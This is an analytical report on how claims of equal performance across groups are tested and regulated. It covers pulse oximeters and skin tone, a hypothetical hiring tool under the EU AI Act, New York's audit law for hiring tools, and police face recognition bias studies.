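The threefold gap may also exaggerate the difference in accuracy if the base rate of low oxygen was higher among the Black patients. For example, an oximeter might miss 30 per cent of low-oxygen cases in everyone and never raise a false alarm. If 5 per cent of one group and 15 per cent of another had low oxygen, 1.6 per cent of reassuring readings would be wrong in the first group and 5.0 per cent in the second. The gap would be about threefold even though the device was equally accurate in both groups.

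Other evidence suggests this is not the whole explanation. Sjoding's team also measured how well the readings separated patients with low oxygen from the rest, using a score that does not depend on how common low oxygen is. On this score, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, the readings scored 0.84 for Black patients and 0.89 for White patients. Later studies compared the average error directly. In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* (Andrist, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2022), readings were on average 4.3 points too high in Black children and 3.5 points too high in White children. Oxygen was actually low for 9.6 per cent of the reassuring readings in Black children and 5.8 per cent in White children.

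*Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found larger errors and more scatter among Black veterans on general wards, where patients are less ill than in intensive care. Even after an oximeter reading had closely matched a blood test, a later normal reading was less likely to be right for these veterans. The largest study in *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* covered about 151,000 pairs of readings taken during operations. On average, readings were 0.6 percentage points too high in Black patients and 0.2 points too low in White patients. The rates of missed low oxygen were 2.1 per cent for Black patients and 1.1 per cent for White patients, much lower than in Sjoding's study.

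The error can also affect other diagnoses. Sleep clinics often use an oximeter to judge the severity of sleep apnoea by counting the pauses in breathing that lower a patient's oxygen. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports a study of this method by Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. In the study, the share of airflow-detected breathing events that the method picked up was about 20 per cent lower in Black participants than in White participants.

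### A manufacturer finds no difference

Some studies have found no meaningful difference. The veterans study cites one with only 19 Black adults, too few to rule out a modest difference. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* (Barker and Wilson, 2022) provides better evidence, with 7,183 pairs of readings from 39 Black and 36 White volunteers. The average error was −0.20 points in Black volunteers and −0.05 in White volunteers, and the root-mean-square errors were almost equal, at 1.42 and 1.35. The oximeter did not miss low oxygen in any Black volunteer.

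Barker was chief science officer and Wilson chief medical officer of Masimo, which makes the device. But their study's design was far stronger than the 2013 guidance required, and the company says it calibrates and tests its oximeters on nearly equal numbers of dark- and light-skinned people. The results make it plausible that better engineering and testing can remove most of the bias in healthy people.

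They also criticised the hospital studies because most combined different makers' devices, so a few bad models could have made good ones look biased. This is a fair point, and buyers need results for each model. The critics also objected that a patient's oxygen can change in the minutes between an oximeter reading and a blood test. That adds error, but it should do so for both Black and White patients. In the study of children, the typical gap was four minutes for both groups.

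Barker and Wilson conclude in the abstract that the device "can be used with equal assurance in people with dark or light skin", but they add that the results do not reflect actual clinical conditions. The volunteers were healthy and had good circulation, whereas many hospital patients have a weak pulse in their fingers, which makes the signal harder to read. Barker and Wilson also cite a 2017 study of infants with low oxygen in which the Masimo device's average error differed by 1.4 points between dark- and light-skinned infants. That was less than the 2.4 points for a competitor's device, but about nine times the difference measured in the company's laboratory.

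### Harm to patients

Doctors use oximeter readings to decide who gets oxygen, who goes to intensive care and, during the Covid-19 pandemic, who qualified for certain drugs. A reading two or three points too high can put a patient who needs treatment above the cut-off for receiving it. *Improving the Accuracy and Equity of Pulse Oximeters* cites research that linked the error to delayed Covid-19 treatment and delayed oxygen.

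The evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence of measurement error. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, concluded that missed low oxygen is likely more common among Black patients. Studies fairly consistently found that patients with missed low oxygen did worse than others. But few examined whether the racial difference in missed low oxygen led to worse outcomes, and those used different methods, so the review called their evidence only suggestive. Patients with missed low oxygen may also be sicker to begin with, and hospital records cannot fully separate the effect of that from the effect of a wrong reading.

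### A test for the difference itself

The FDA warned the public in February 2021 that skin pigmentation can affect oximeter readings. It then held two expert panels and issued a discussion paper before publishing a draft of new guidance on 7 January 2025, FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). The draft asks for much more than the 2013 version:

| | 2013 guidance | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
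| Healthy volunteers | 10 or more | 150 or more |
| Pairs of readings | 200 or more | 3,000 or more |
| Skin tone | Two "darkly pigmented" people or 15%, whichever is more | At least 25% in each of three groups |
| How testers assess skin tone | Not specified | Ten-shade colour scale and an instrument |
| Pooled error, finger clip | 3.0 points or less | Under 3 points, with 95% confidence |
| Difference in bias between groups | No limit | Under 1.5 points at saturations above 85%, under 3.5 points from 70 to 85% |

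Testers would compare each volunteer's forehead with the Monk Skin Tone scale, which runs from 1 to 10, and sort people into groups of 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10. They would also measure skin colour with an instrument, including at the sensor site, and check whether the oximeter's error grows as skin gets darker. At least half of the darkest group would have to fall below a set value on the instrument, which helps prevent a maker from filling that group with people who only just belong in it.

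The limit on the difference matters more than any other change because it shifts the burden of proof to the maker. Under the 2013 guidance, a small trial helped the maker because it was unlikely to reveal a difference. The draft expects the maker to show with 95 per cent confidence that the difference is below the limit, so a small trial would count against the maker. In the earlier example with two dark-skinned and eight light-skinned volunteers, the maker could not rule out a difference of 1.5 points, even if the two groups had identical average errors, because the uncertainty is 2.7 points. With 38 people in each group, the uncertainty falls to about 0.7 points, and a device with an observed difference of 0.5 would pass.

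The draft's main test still uses healthy volunteers, partly because nobody can ethically lower a sick patient's oxygen for a test. It would not show how a device performs on patients with poor circulation, so in 2022 the FDA commissioned the University of California San Francisco and Stanford University to study hospital patients. The draft's limit for low saturations is also generous, since a device that reads two points higher on dark skin at a saturation of 80 per cent would normally pass.

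### Objections and delay

More than 50 organisations and individuals commented on the draft, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, which represent device makers, objected that the draft departs from the international standard for oximeters. AdvaMed added that the FDA had increased clinical testing without enough justification, contrary to the agency's own policy of asking for the least burdensome evidence.

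The first objection has some merit, because a company that sells worldwide does not want to run separate trials for each regulator. The second is less convincing. If people with the same skin tone differ by a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the true difference between two groups is 0.5, a maker needs about 36 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the difference is under 1.5. Three groups would need 108 people, and comparing every pair takes somewhat more, so 150 is reasonable. The maker of a more consistent device could show the same with fewer people, and the FDA could allow for that.

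Outside the industry, the consumer group Public Citizen wrote that the draft generally strengthens the standards for new oximeters. Lipnick and colleagues welcomed it but warned that it could have unintended negative consequences unless the FDA refined it. The California Attorney General also sent the agency comments.

The FDA has still not finalised the guidance nearly two years after publishing the draft, so the 2013 guidance still applies. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* included it only in a list of documents "under construction", outside the agency's two priority lists. Taylor reports that it moved up to the second-tier list for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

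Oximeters that the FDA has already cleared can stay on sale. The draft recommends that their makers collect data on performance across skin tones, from a laboratory study or from ordinary use, and submit it in a new 510(k). The FDA would aim to review the data within 30 days if the device had not changed significantly. A maker whose submission succeeded could state on the packaging that the device performs comparably across skin tones, and the FDA would publish a list of these devices. The draft sets no deadline for any of these steps. The list might still have an effect if hospitals refused to buy unlisted devices.

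Companies have begun to claim equal performance openly. Medtronic describes a newly cleared system as "designed to support" more consistent readings across skin tones, which is a statement about the design, not a test result. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports an error of 1.6 points "across diverse skin tones". A pooled error this low leaves much less room for bias than the old limit of 3 points, but the difference between groups could still be large enough to fail the draft's test. If a fifth of the volunteers had dark skin and the scatter was 1.4 points in everyone, the device could read 1.7 points higher on dark skin and still have a pooled error of 1.6. Philips may have separate results for each group, which hospitals should ask for.

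The draft does not cover oximeters sold for sport, aviation or general wellness, and the FDA does not review them before they go on sale.

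## A hiring tool under the EU AI Act's conformity assessment

Claims about software that screens job applicants are easy to make and hard to check, because nobody finds out how well the rejected people would have done the job. A blood test, by contrast, can show that a pulse oximeter was wrong.

A hypothetical company with 80 employees sells CV-screening software that reads applications and shortlists candidates for a recruiter. The company advertises it as "87 per cent accurate and free of gender bias", which combines a classification claim with an equal-performance claim. Under the EU's AI Act, the company is the provider and the employers who use the software are deployers.

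No claim like this has yet passed or failed under the Act, because the duties for high-risk systems have not started. An amendment of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the starting date for listed uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety law regulates, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. This section therefore describes the rules as they will apply.

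### Leaving the high-risk class

SpringLex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)*, a copy of the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. A provider can still avoid the high-risk duties under Article 6(3) if its system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 6* gives four ways to qualify: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a finished human activity, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment.

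The company can't avoid the high-risk classification by arguing that shortlisting only prepares for a recruiter's final choice, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. EU law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance their performance at work, which clearly includes scoring applicants. A program that only converted CVs into a common format might qualify as preparatory.

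The provider makes this decision itself. It has to write down its reasons before selling the system, show them to the authorities on request and enter the system in an EU database. The European Commission proposed dropping the database entry, but Parliament and the member states kept it, according to the law firm Cooley. They shortened it, so a provider must still name the condition it relies on but no longer has to summarise its grounds. A journalist could therefore find out that a hiring tool had left the high-risk class as "preparatory", but not why the provider thought it qualified.

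The Commission had until 2 February 2026 to issue guidelines on classification. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) date from May and include a section on the role of human involvement.

### The file behind the claim

Once the company accepts that its system is high-risk, it has to produce the following evidence:

| Step | What the company produces | Who sees it |
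|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Known risks, measures against them, test results | Authorities on request |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Origin of the data, assumptions about what they measure, examination for bias | Authorities on request |
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | One file with the design, data, metrics and signed test reports | Authorities on request, for ten years |
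| Human oversight (Article 14) | Controls in the software and guidance for recruiters | Employers |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | Declared accuracy and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use | Employers, and the public through the database |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Written procedures for design, testing, data and incident reports | Authorities on request |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43, Annex VI) | The company's own check of the file and procedures | Authorities on request |
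| Declaration and registration (Articles 47–49) | Signed declaration of conformity, CE mark, database entry | Public |

One demanding requirement is that the company test the tool against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The trial of the retinal screening system IDx-DR also had thresholds fixed in advance, but the FDA judged whether the results were good enough. For the hiring tool, the company chooses the metric, sets the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

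Article 10 requires data that are "relevant, sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. The company must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps against them. It must also record what it assumes the data measure. This record is probably the most important entry in a hiring tool's file, because if the company trained the system on past hiring decisions, the data count as "suitable" the kind of person recruiters used to pick.

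To test for bias, the company needs to know who belongs to which group. EU law gives the strictest protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health. Gender is not among them, so the company can use it under ordinary data-protection rules. The original Act let only providers of high-risk systems process special-category data to find and correct bias. The amendment's Article 4a extends this permission to employers who use high-risk systems and to the makers and users of other AI systems and models, but does not require these additional groups to look for bias. Cooley reports that the Commission had proposed a looser test, but the legislators restored the condition that the processing be strictly necessary.

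Article 4a lets the company use sensitive data to detect and correct bias only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate. The company must keep the data from other parties and delete it once it has corrected the bias. These safeguards protect applicants, but they could make it hard for an outside auditor to repeat the company's test. They also make "free of gender bias" a convenient claim, since gender is one of the easier characteristics to test for and a good result doesn't show whether the tool is biased on ethnicity or disability.

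### Fair by one measure, unfair by another

Suppose the company tests two versions of its software on 200 old applications, half from men and half from women. Experienced recruiters have judged 40 of the men and 20 of the women suitable. Both versions treat the men identically:

| | Suitable people shortlisted | Unsuitable people shortlisted | Total shortlisted | Suitable share of the shortlist |
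|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men, either version | 32 of 40 (80%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 38 | 84% |
| 100 women, version A | 16 of 20 (80%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 24 | 67% |
| 100 women, version B | 8 of 20 (40%) | 30 of 80 (38%) | 38 | 21% |

Version A makes errors at the same rates for both sexes, so the company can call it unbiased. But it shortlists 24 women and 38 men, a ratio of 0.63. That is below the 0.8 threshold in the "four-fifths rule", which US agencies use as a warning sign of discrimination.

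Version B has a perfect ratio of 1.0, so the company could call it unbiased too. It reaches that ratio by choosing women almost at random. Eight of the 38 women it chooses are suitable, and drawing 38 by lot would have produced seven or eight. A suitable woman is half as likely to be chosen as a suitable man.

Version A is more accurate than version B, though by less than one might hope. Version A gets 174 of the 200 applicants right (the advertised 87 per cent). Version B gets 72 per cent right, compared with 70 per cent for a program that rejected everybody.

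The AI Act does not specify which fairness measure to use or how large a gap is too large. It refers to discrimination "prohibited under Union law", which gives some guidance. A practice that puts women at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can justify it with a legitimate aim and appropriate, necessary means. The ratio of 0.63 would therefore start a legal argument about version A, and the employer would use version A's equal error rates as part of its defence.

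Even that defence rests on little data. Both rates are 80 per cent, but with only 40 suitable men and 20 suitable women, the difference between them is uncertain by about 21 percentage points either way. To reduce the uncertainty to 5 points, the company would need about 370 suitable women, which means applications from about 1,850 women and as many men if the share of suitable applicants in each group stays the same.

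A larger sample would not help if the recruiters' judgements were biased. Suppose 30 of the women were suitable, but the recruiters recognised only 20 of them. Version A would shortlist 16 of those 20. If it treated the other ten like unsuitable applicants, it would shortlist about one of them. In total it would shortlist 17 of the 30 suitable women, or 57 per cent, but the company's test would still show 80 per cent.

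### What the recruiter and the employer learn

Under Article 14, the company must design the software so that people can oversee it effectively. Recruiters must be able to understand its limits and override its output. The company must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

A recruiter who reads only version A's shortlist can remove the 14 unsuitable people on it, but never sees the 12 suitable people among the other 138 applications. Reading 20 of those rejected applications at random would turn up one or two of them. Human oversight of a shortlist therefore corrects only wrongful inclusions, unless the employer also has someone read a sample of the rejected applications. The Act requires two people to confirm a match by a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it (with some exceptions for police and border authorities),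 but it has no such rule for hiring.

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but doesn't set a number. The company must declare the level and the metric in the instructions for use. It could declare 87 per cent overall and give no figures for particular groups, because the instructions need to cover those only "when appropriate". Leaving out the figures for women would be hard to defend for a product advertised as free of gender bias, but the company makes the first decision about what is appropriate.

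The software must also log its operation automatically, and the company must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. An authority could perhaps use these logs to check how many men and women the system actually shortlisted. It could not calculate the error rates, because the logs do not show who would have been good at the job.

### The missing standards

The lack of numbers in the law is reasonable because the same articles cover CV filters, exam software and power grid controls, and no single error rate would suit them all. Harmonised standards are supposed to turn words like "appropriate" into procedures that a provider can follow.

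These standards are late. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reports that on 10 July 2026 drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were out for public consultation. The drafts on bias (prEN 18283) and data quality (prEN 18284), which matter most for a hiring tool, had gone to the Commission, and their consultation was due in September. The standard on quality management had passed its formal vote and was due to be published that summer, after which the Commission still had to harmonise it. Such a standard can help the company organise its testing, but it does not settle what result counts as unbiased.

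The Commission had wanted the high-risk duties to start once it had confirmed that standards or similar tools were available, or on fixed dates at the latest. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a research briefing for the European Parliament, reports that SME United, which represents small firms, wanted to keep the link to standards, while the technology association CCIA Europe preferred fixed dates. The final law has fixed dates, so the duties will begin in December 2027 even if the bias standard is unfinished. In the meantime, some national authorities are issuing their own guidance, such as the non-binding guide to conformity assessment from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor.

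### Internal control

The conformity assessment itself is short, with three checks set out in *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*. The company verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It examines its technical documentation to see whether the software meets the requirements. It also verifies that its development process and its plans for monitoring the product after sale match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and registers the system. Nobody outside the company has to read the documentation before the first employer uses the software. The CE mark on a hiring tool therefore records only the company's own conclusion, though a buyer may take it as a sign of outside approval.

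Internal control is the only procedure for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment, education and policing. The exception is biometrics, which covers remote identification, sorting people by sensitive characteristics and recognising emotions. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* sets out that the provider of a biometric system can choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or, where available, the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, which is an outside assessor. The missing standards would therefore mean that a face matcher needs outside assessment, while a hiring tool would still go through internal control.

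The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the notified body's procedure. The notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, then monitors the quality system. It can obtain the training and test data and demand more tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself. As a last resort, it can access the trained model. When the intended users are police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisor replaces the notified body.

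A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The definition excludes changes that the provider foresaw in its first assessment, so the company can plan there to retrain its software every month without needing a new assessment each time. The FDA's predetermined change control plans work in much the same way, except that the FDA has to accept the plan, while a company using the Act's internal control procedure accepts its own.

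The company can also avoid the assessment for years if it lawfully sells one copy before 2 December 2027. It can then keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Software makers change their products constantly, so the exemption may not last long. But the amendment does not settle whether retraining on new CVs counts as a significant design change. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

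### Medical devices, machines and armies

An AI system that is also a medical device can fall under both EU device law and the AI Act. The Act treats the system as high-risk if device law requires a third party to assess it. Niestadt reports that several business organisations asked in March 2026 for AI in products that already have safety rules to fall under sectoral law alone. The legislators agreed for machinery, but medical devices stay under both laws. Their manufacturers go through a single procedure, set by device law, that includes the AI Act's requirements.

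The amendment also requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, which AI Act duties can be limited because product law already gives equal or better protection. This is sensible if device law provides the same protection, but a device rule about overall clinical performance does not necessarily replace a duty to examine training data for bias. Niestadt summarises comments from the Standing Committee of European Doctors, which warned that revisions of the device rules themselves might make the AI Act's safeguards inapplicable. Existing device assessors can judge the AI requirements if the authorities have already checked their independence and technical competence. These assessors must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

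The Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army that bought the CV screener to recruit office staff might have to argue about what "exclusively" covers. A targeting system is clearly outside the Act, so its legal review is the one required by Article 36.

### The assessor who never tested an implant

Having a notified body check hiring tools as well may not be enough, as the case of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows. PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had assessed PIP's quality system since 1997. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports of unusually frequent ruptures. By then hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants.

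Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was using the wrong silicone. The case reached the EU Court of Justice, which ruled on 16 February 2017. According to the judgment, TÜV's assessors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never examined its business records or had an implant tested.

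The Court held that the law then in force did not impose a general duty on notified bodies to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. But if a notified body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, and left it to national law to decide when a careless one must pay compensation. Schmitt lost in Germany later that year. In France, the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

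PIP committed deliberate fraud, and TÜV Rheinland maintained that it was also a victim. Most unsupported claims about software are probably honest mistakes or optimism, which an assessor is more likely to catch by reading the documents. But TÜV Rheinland's assessors had checked whether PIP's paperwork was in order, and the problem was in the product. An assessor of AI could make the same mistake by approving a well-written bias procedure without running the software on any CVs.

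Testing software is easier than testing implants. An assessor could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and count how often the result changes. Annex VII allows assessors to run such tests. It requires only periodic audits, while EU medical device law now requires unannounced audits at least once every five years.

### New York's experiment with published audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

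The auditor calculates impact ratios, which divide each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. This law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.4 complies once it has published the figure, though it may be breaking other laws. The measure also has the weakness shown in the table above. An audit by sex would give version B a perfect score and version A 0.63, although version A treats suitable women far better.

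For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that published nothing is breaking the law or is not covered by it. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet that test. An employer with a bad ratio has an incentive to decide that its tool does not.

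Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and found that auditors struggled to get data from employers. The law did not clearly define who counts as independent, and the interviewees disagreed about what a proper audit involves.

The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors looked at the same companies and identified at least 17 potential cases. The auditors also made test calls to the city's helpline, and three-quarters of the calls about hiring tools never reached the right department.

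The low number of complaints is unsurprising, because rejected applicants rarely know whether software made the decision and never see how it treated other applicants. A regulator that waits for complaints about a hiring tool will therefore receive few, even if the tool is very biased.

### Is self-assessment good enough?

One argument for internal control is that an outside assessment would add fees and delay, which would burden a firm with 80 employees more than a large competitor. According to Niestadt, the Commission first estimated that compliance would cost a company at most €10,000, but has since accepted that several costs could be higher. The amendment already allows smaller firms to use a simplified documentation form, and allows many of them to use a simplified quality system.

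Expertise is another reason to let the company assess its own tool. The company knows its data and software better than any outsider, and notified bodies for AI are only now being set up. If all listed uses needed a certificate in December 2027, many providers would probably have to wait for assessors who had never examined a hiring tool. EU law also lets manufacturers declare the conformity of many ordinary products themselves, including most toys made to harmonised standards.

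Defenders also point out that market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale, can demand the company's documentation and data sets, and in some cases the source code. National equality bodies can obtain the documentation through these authorities. The authorities can also order a company to withdraw a system. Breaches of the high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized firms, whichever is lower). New York's department has much weaker powers, with fines of $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

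The fine's deterrent effect depends on how often the authority inspects companies. Suppose the imagined company has a turnover of €20 million, so its maximum fine is €600,000. If the authority examined 2 per cent of such companies each year and always imposed the maximum on offenders, a company that ignored the rules would pay an average of €12,000 a year, about what the Commission once thought compliance would cost. Since real fines are usually below the maximum, a cynical company would save money by ignoring the rules. A withdrawal order or lost customers would hurt more, but those also depend on somebody finding the problem.

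Critics have focused on what stays inside the company. Niestadt reports that the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's legislators, did not want a provider's decision that its system is not high-risk to remain purely internal. Civil-society groups and the EU's data-protection bodies successfully opposed the plan to end registration. Registration makes public that a system exists and what its provider declares about it, but gives no one outside the company a reason to believe the declaration.

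The criticism is more convincing for the equal-performance claim than for most of the file. An employer may notice after a few months that the shortlists are full of unsuitable people, but will not notice the suitable women who never appear on them. The market therefore does not correct this kind of error, and the Act leaves the provider to check for it alone until an authority asks to see the file.

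A cheaper remedy than third-party certification for every hiring tool would be to require providers to publish, for each group they claim to treat equally, how many people they tested, how many the system shortlisted and how many suitable ones it missed. These figures would immediately expose version B. The Act already requires the instructions for use to include performance figures for particular groups, but only "when appropriate", and deleting those two words would achieve most of this.

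## Face recognition and weapons scanners before courts and consumer regulators

South Wales Police began scanning faces in public in May 2017, and nobody had to approve the software first. The force used NeoFace Watch, from the Japanese company NEC, which compares faces on a live camera feed with a watchlist and alerts officers to possible matches. Across 50 deployments in 2017 and 2018, it may have scanned half a million faces. A court examined the software for racial and sex bias only because a man in the crowd sued.

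### What South Wales Police had not found out

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said the cameras had caught him on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and outside a defence exhibition the following March. He lost in the High Court in 2019 but won on three of his five grounds on appeal. One concerned the public sector equality duty, which requires public authorities to consider how a policy might affect different groups before they adopt it. The Court of Appeal explained in *R (Bridges) v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) that an authority that lacks the relevant information must take reasonable steps to get it. It cannot delegate the duty to anyone else, including a vendor.

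The force relied partly on an officer's review of 290 alerts, of which 208 were wrong. The officer saw no sign of bias because white northern Europeans accounted for 98.5 per cent of the false alerts and 98 per cent of the correct ones. The judges rejected this reasoning because he did not know the racial makeup of the crowd that had walked past the cameras. Only about three false alerts involved people from other groups. If those groups made up 1.5 per cent of the crowd, their risk of a false alert was about the same as white people's. If they made up 0.5 per cent, their risk was three times as high, and at 6 per cent it was about a quarter as high. The force could not find out their actual share because it deleted unmatched faces immediately to protect privacy.

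The figures for men and women are also ambiguous. Alerts were wrong 82 per cent of the time for women and 66 per cent for men, but men received more false alerts (124 against 84). Unbiased software could produce both results if the watchlists contained few women and more men walked past.

An employee of the vendor said that NEC had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. He would not give details, which he called commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, therefore could not say whether this software was biased. The court found the secrecy understandable, but held that it did not release the police from their duty.

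The force also pointed out that two people, at least one of them a police officer, had to agree with a match before anyone approached the person. The lower court had found this safeguard persuasive. The appeal judges replied that people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying strangers, and that the force did not learn from the check whether the software was biased.

The Court of Appeal held that the force had broken the law by never trying to find out, "either directly or by way of independent verification", whether the software was biased. The court did not find that it was biased. It had no evidence of that, and the judges said it was not their role to choose between the experts. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, describe the underlying problem as whether the government or the person affected should have to test a government algorithm. Bridges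 could never have tested this one, so requiring him to prove bias would have protected any force that avoided looking for it.

The judges gave too much weight to the training data. A tester can measure bias without that data by running known faces through the finished software and counting the errors.

### Extras on Oxford Street

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested face recognition software for the London and South Wales police. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes how 405 people, mostly from agencies that supply film extras, walked past police cameras during five real deployments in the summer of 2022. Four were in central London, and the fifth was on the Cardiff street where Bridges had been. The participants were not on the police watchlists. NPL saved the footage and later ran it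 against about 178,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. Any match between a participant and one of these photographs was false. NPL then added the participants' own photographs to see how often the software recognised them.

The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold that the police can change. The choice of threshold had a large effect on the results:

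| Threshold | Walks on which the software recognised the participant | Asian participants falsely matched (of 98) | Black (of 111) | White (of 170) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

At the lowest threshold, the software falsely matched a fifth of the Black participants and fewer than 2 per cent of the White ones. A police watchlist is much smaller than 178,000 images, so false alerts on the street are rarer. Suppose the watchlist has 10,000 images and 30,000 people pass the cameras in a day, 20 of whom are wanted. By Mansfield's estimates, at a threshold of 0.60 the police would find about 17 of the 20 and get about 4 false alerts. At 0.56 they would find about 19 and get about 20 false alerts, which would fall disproportionately on Black people.

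The study recommends a threshold of 0.60 or above and calls the software "equitable" there, partly because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. That conclusion is doubtful. With slightly looser face-detection settings, which raised recognition at 0.60 to 89 per cent, the software falsely matched seven people, all of them Asian or Black. Those two groups made 55 per cent of the walks, so if everyone had faced the same risk, all seven would have come from them only about one time in 65. This comparison is slightly unfair because the pattern was chosen after seeing the data, but the same pattern appears clearly at lower thresholds. Treating a non-significant difference as equality also makes it easier to pass with a small test, as the FDA's old guidance on pulse oximeters did.

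A better argument for 0.60 is that false alerts of any kind are rare at that setting, about one for every 6,000 people who walk past. The risk was about 1 in 4,300 for a Black man and below 1 in 10,000 for a White man.

The police and their critics emphasised different parts of this result. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* reported that at some settings there is no statistically significant difference between groups. Big Brother Watch (2023), a civil liberties group, said that the study confirmed significant race and sex biases, which the police could reduce by changing the settings. Both statements concern the same software, so a claim of equal performance has to include the threshold setting.

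### The national database

British police also search stored photographs. An officer submits an image, for example from a shop camera, and software looks for similar faces among about 19 million custody images in the Police National Database. Police have had this function since 2013 and run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The Home Office did not commission an independent test of the current software, made by Cognitec, until winter 2023.

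The software looked excellent on the usual measure. When the person was in the test database of 180,000 images, the correct photograph came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The problem appeared when NPL searched for people who were not in it. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the share of those searches that returned at least one wrong candidate:

| Threshold | Correct person found, all groups | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
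|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the combined figure for Black men and women was 5.5 per cent, which hides the gap between them. People whose custody photographs resemble the submitted images can become suspects, so they bear the risk rather than the people in those images. A high threshold protects them but creates a different inequality. At 0.90, the software found 98 per cent of the Asian people it should have found, 91 per cent of the White people and 87 per cent of the Black people.

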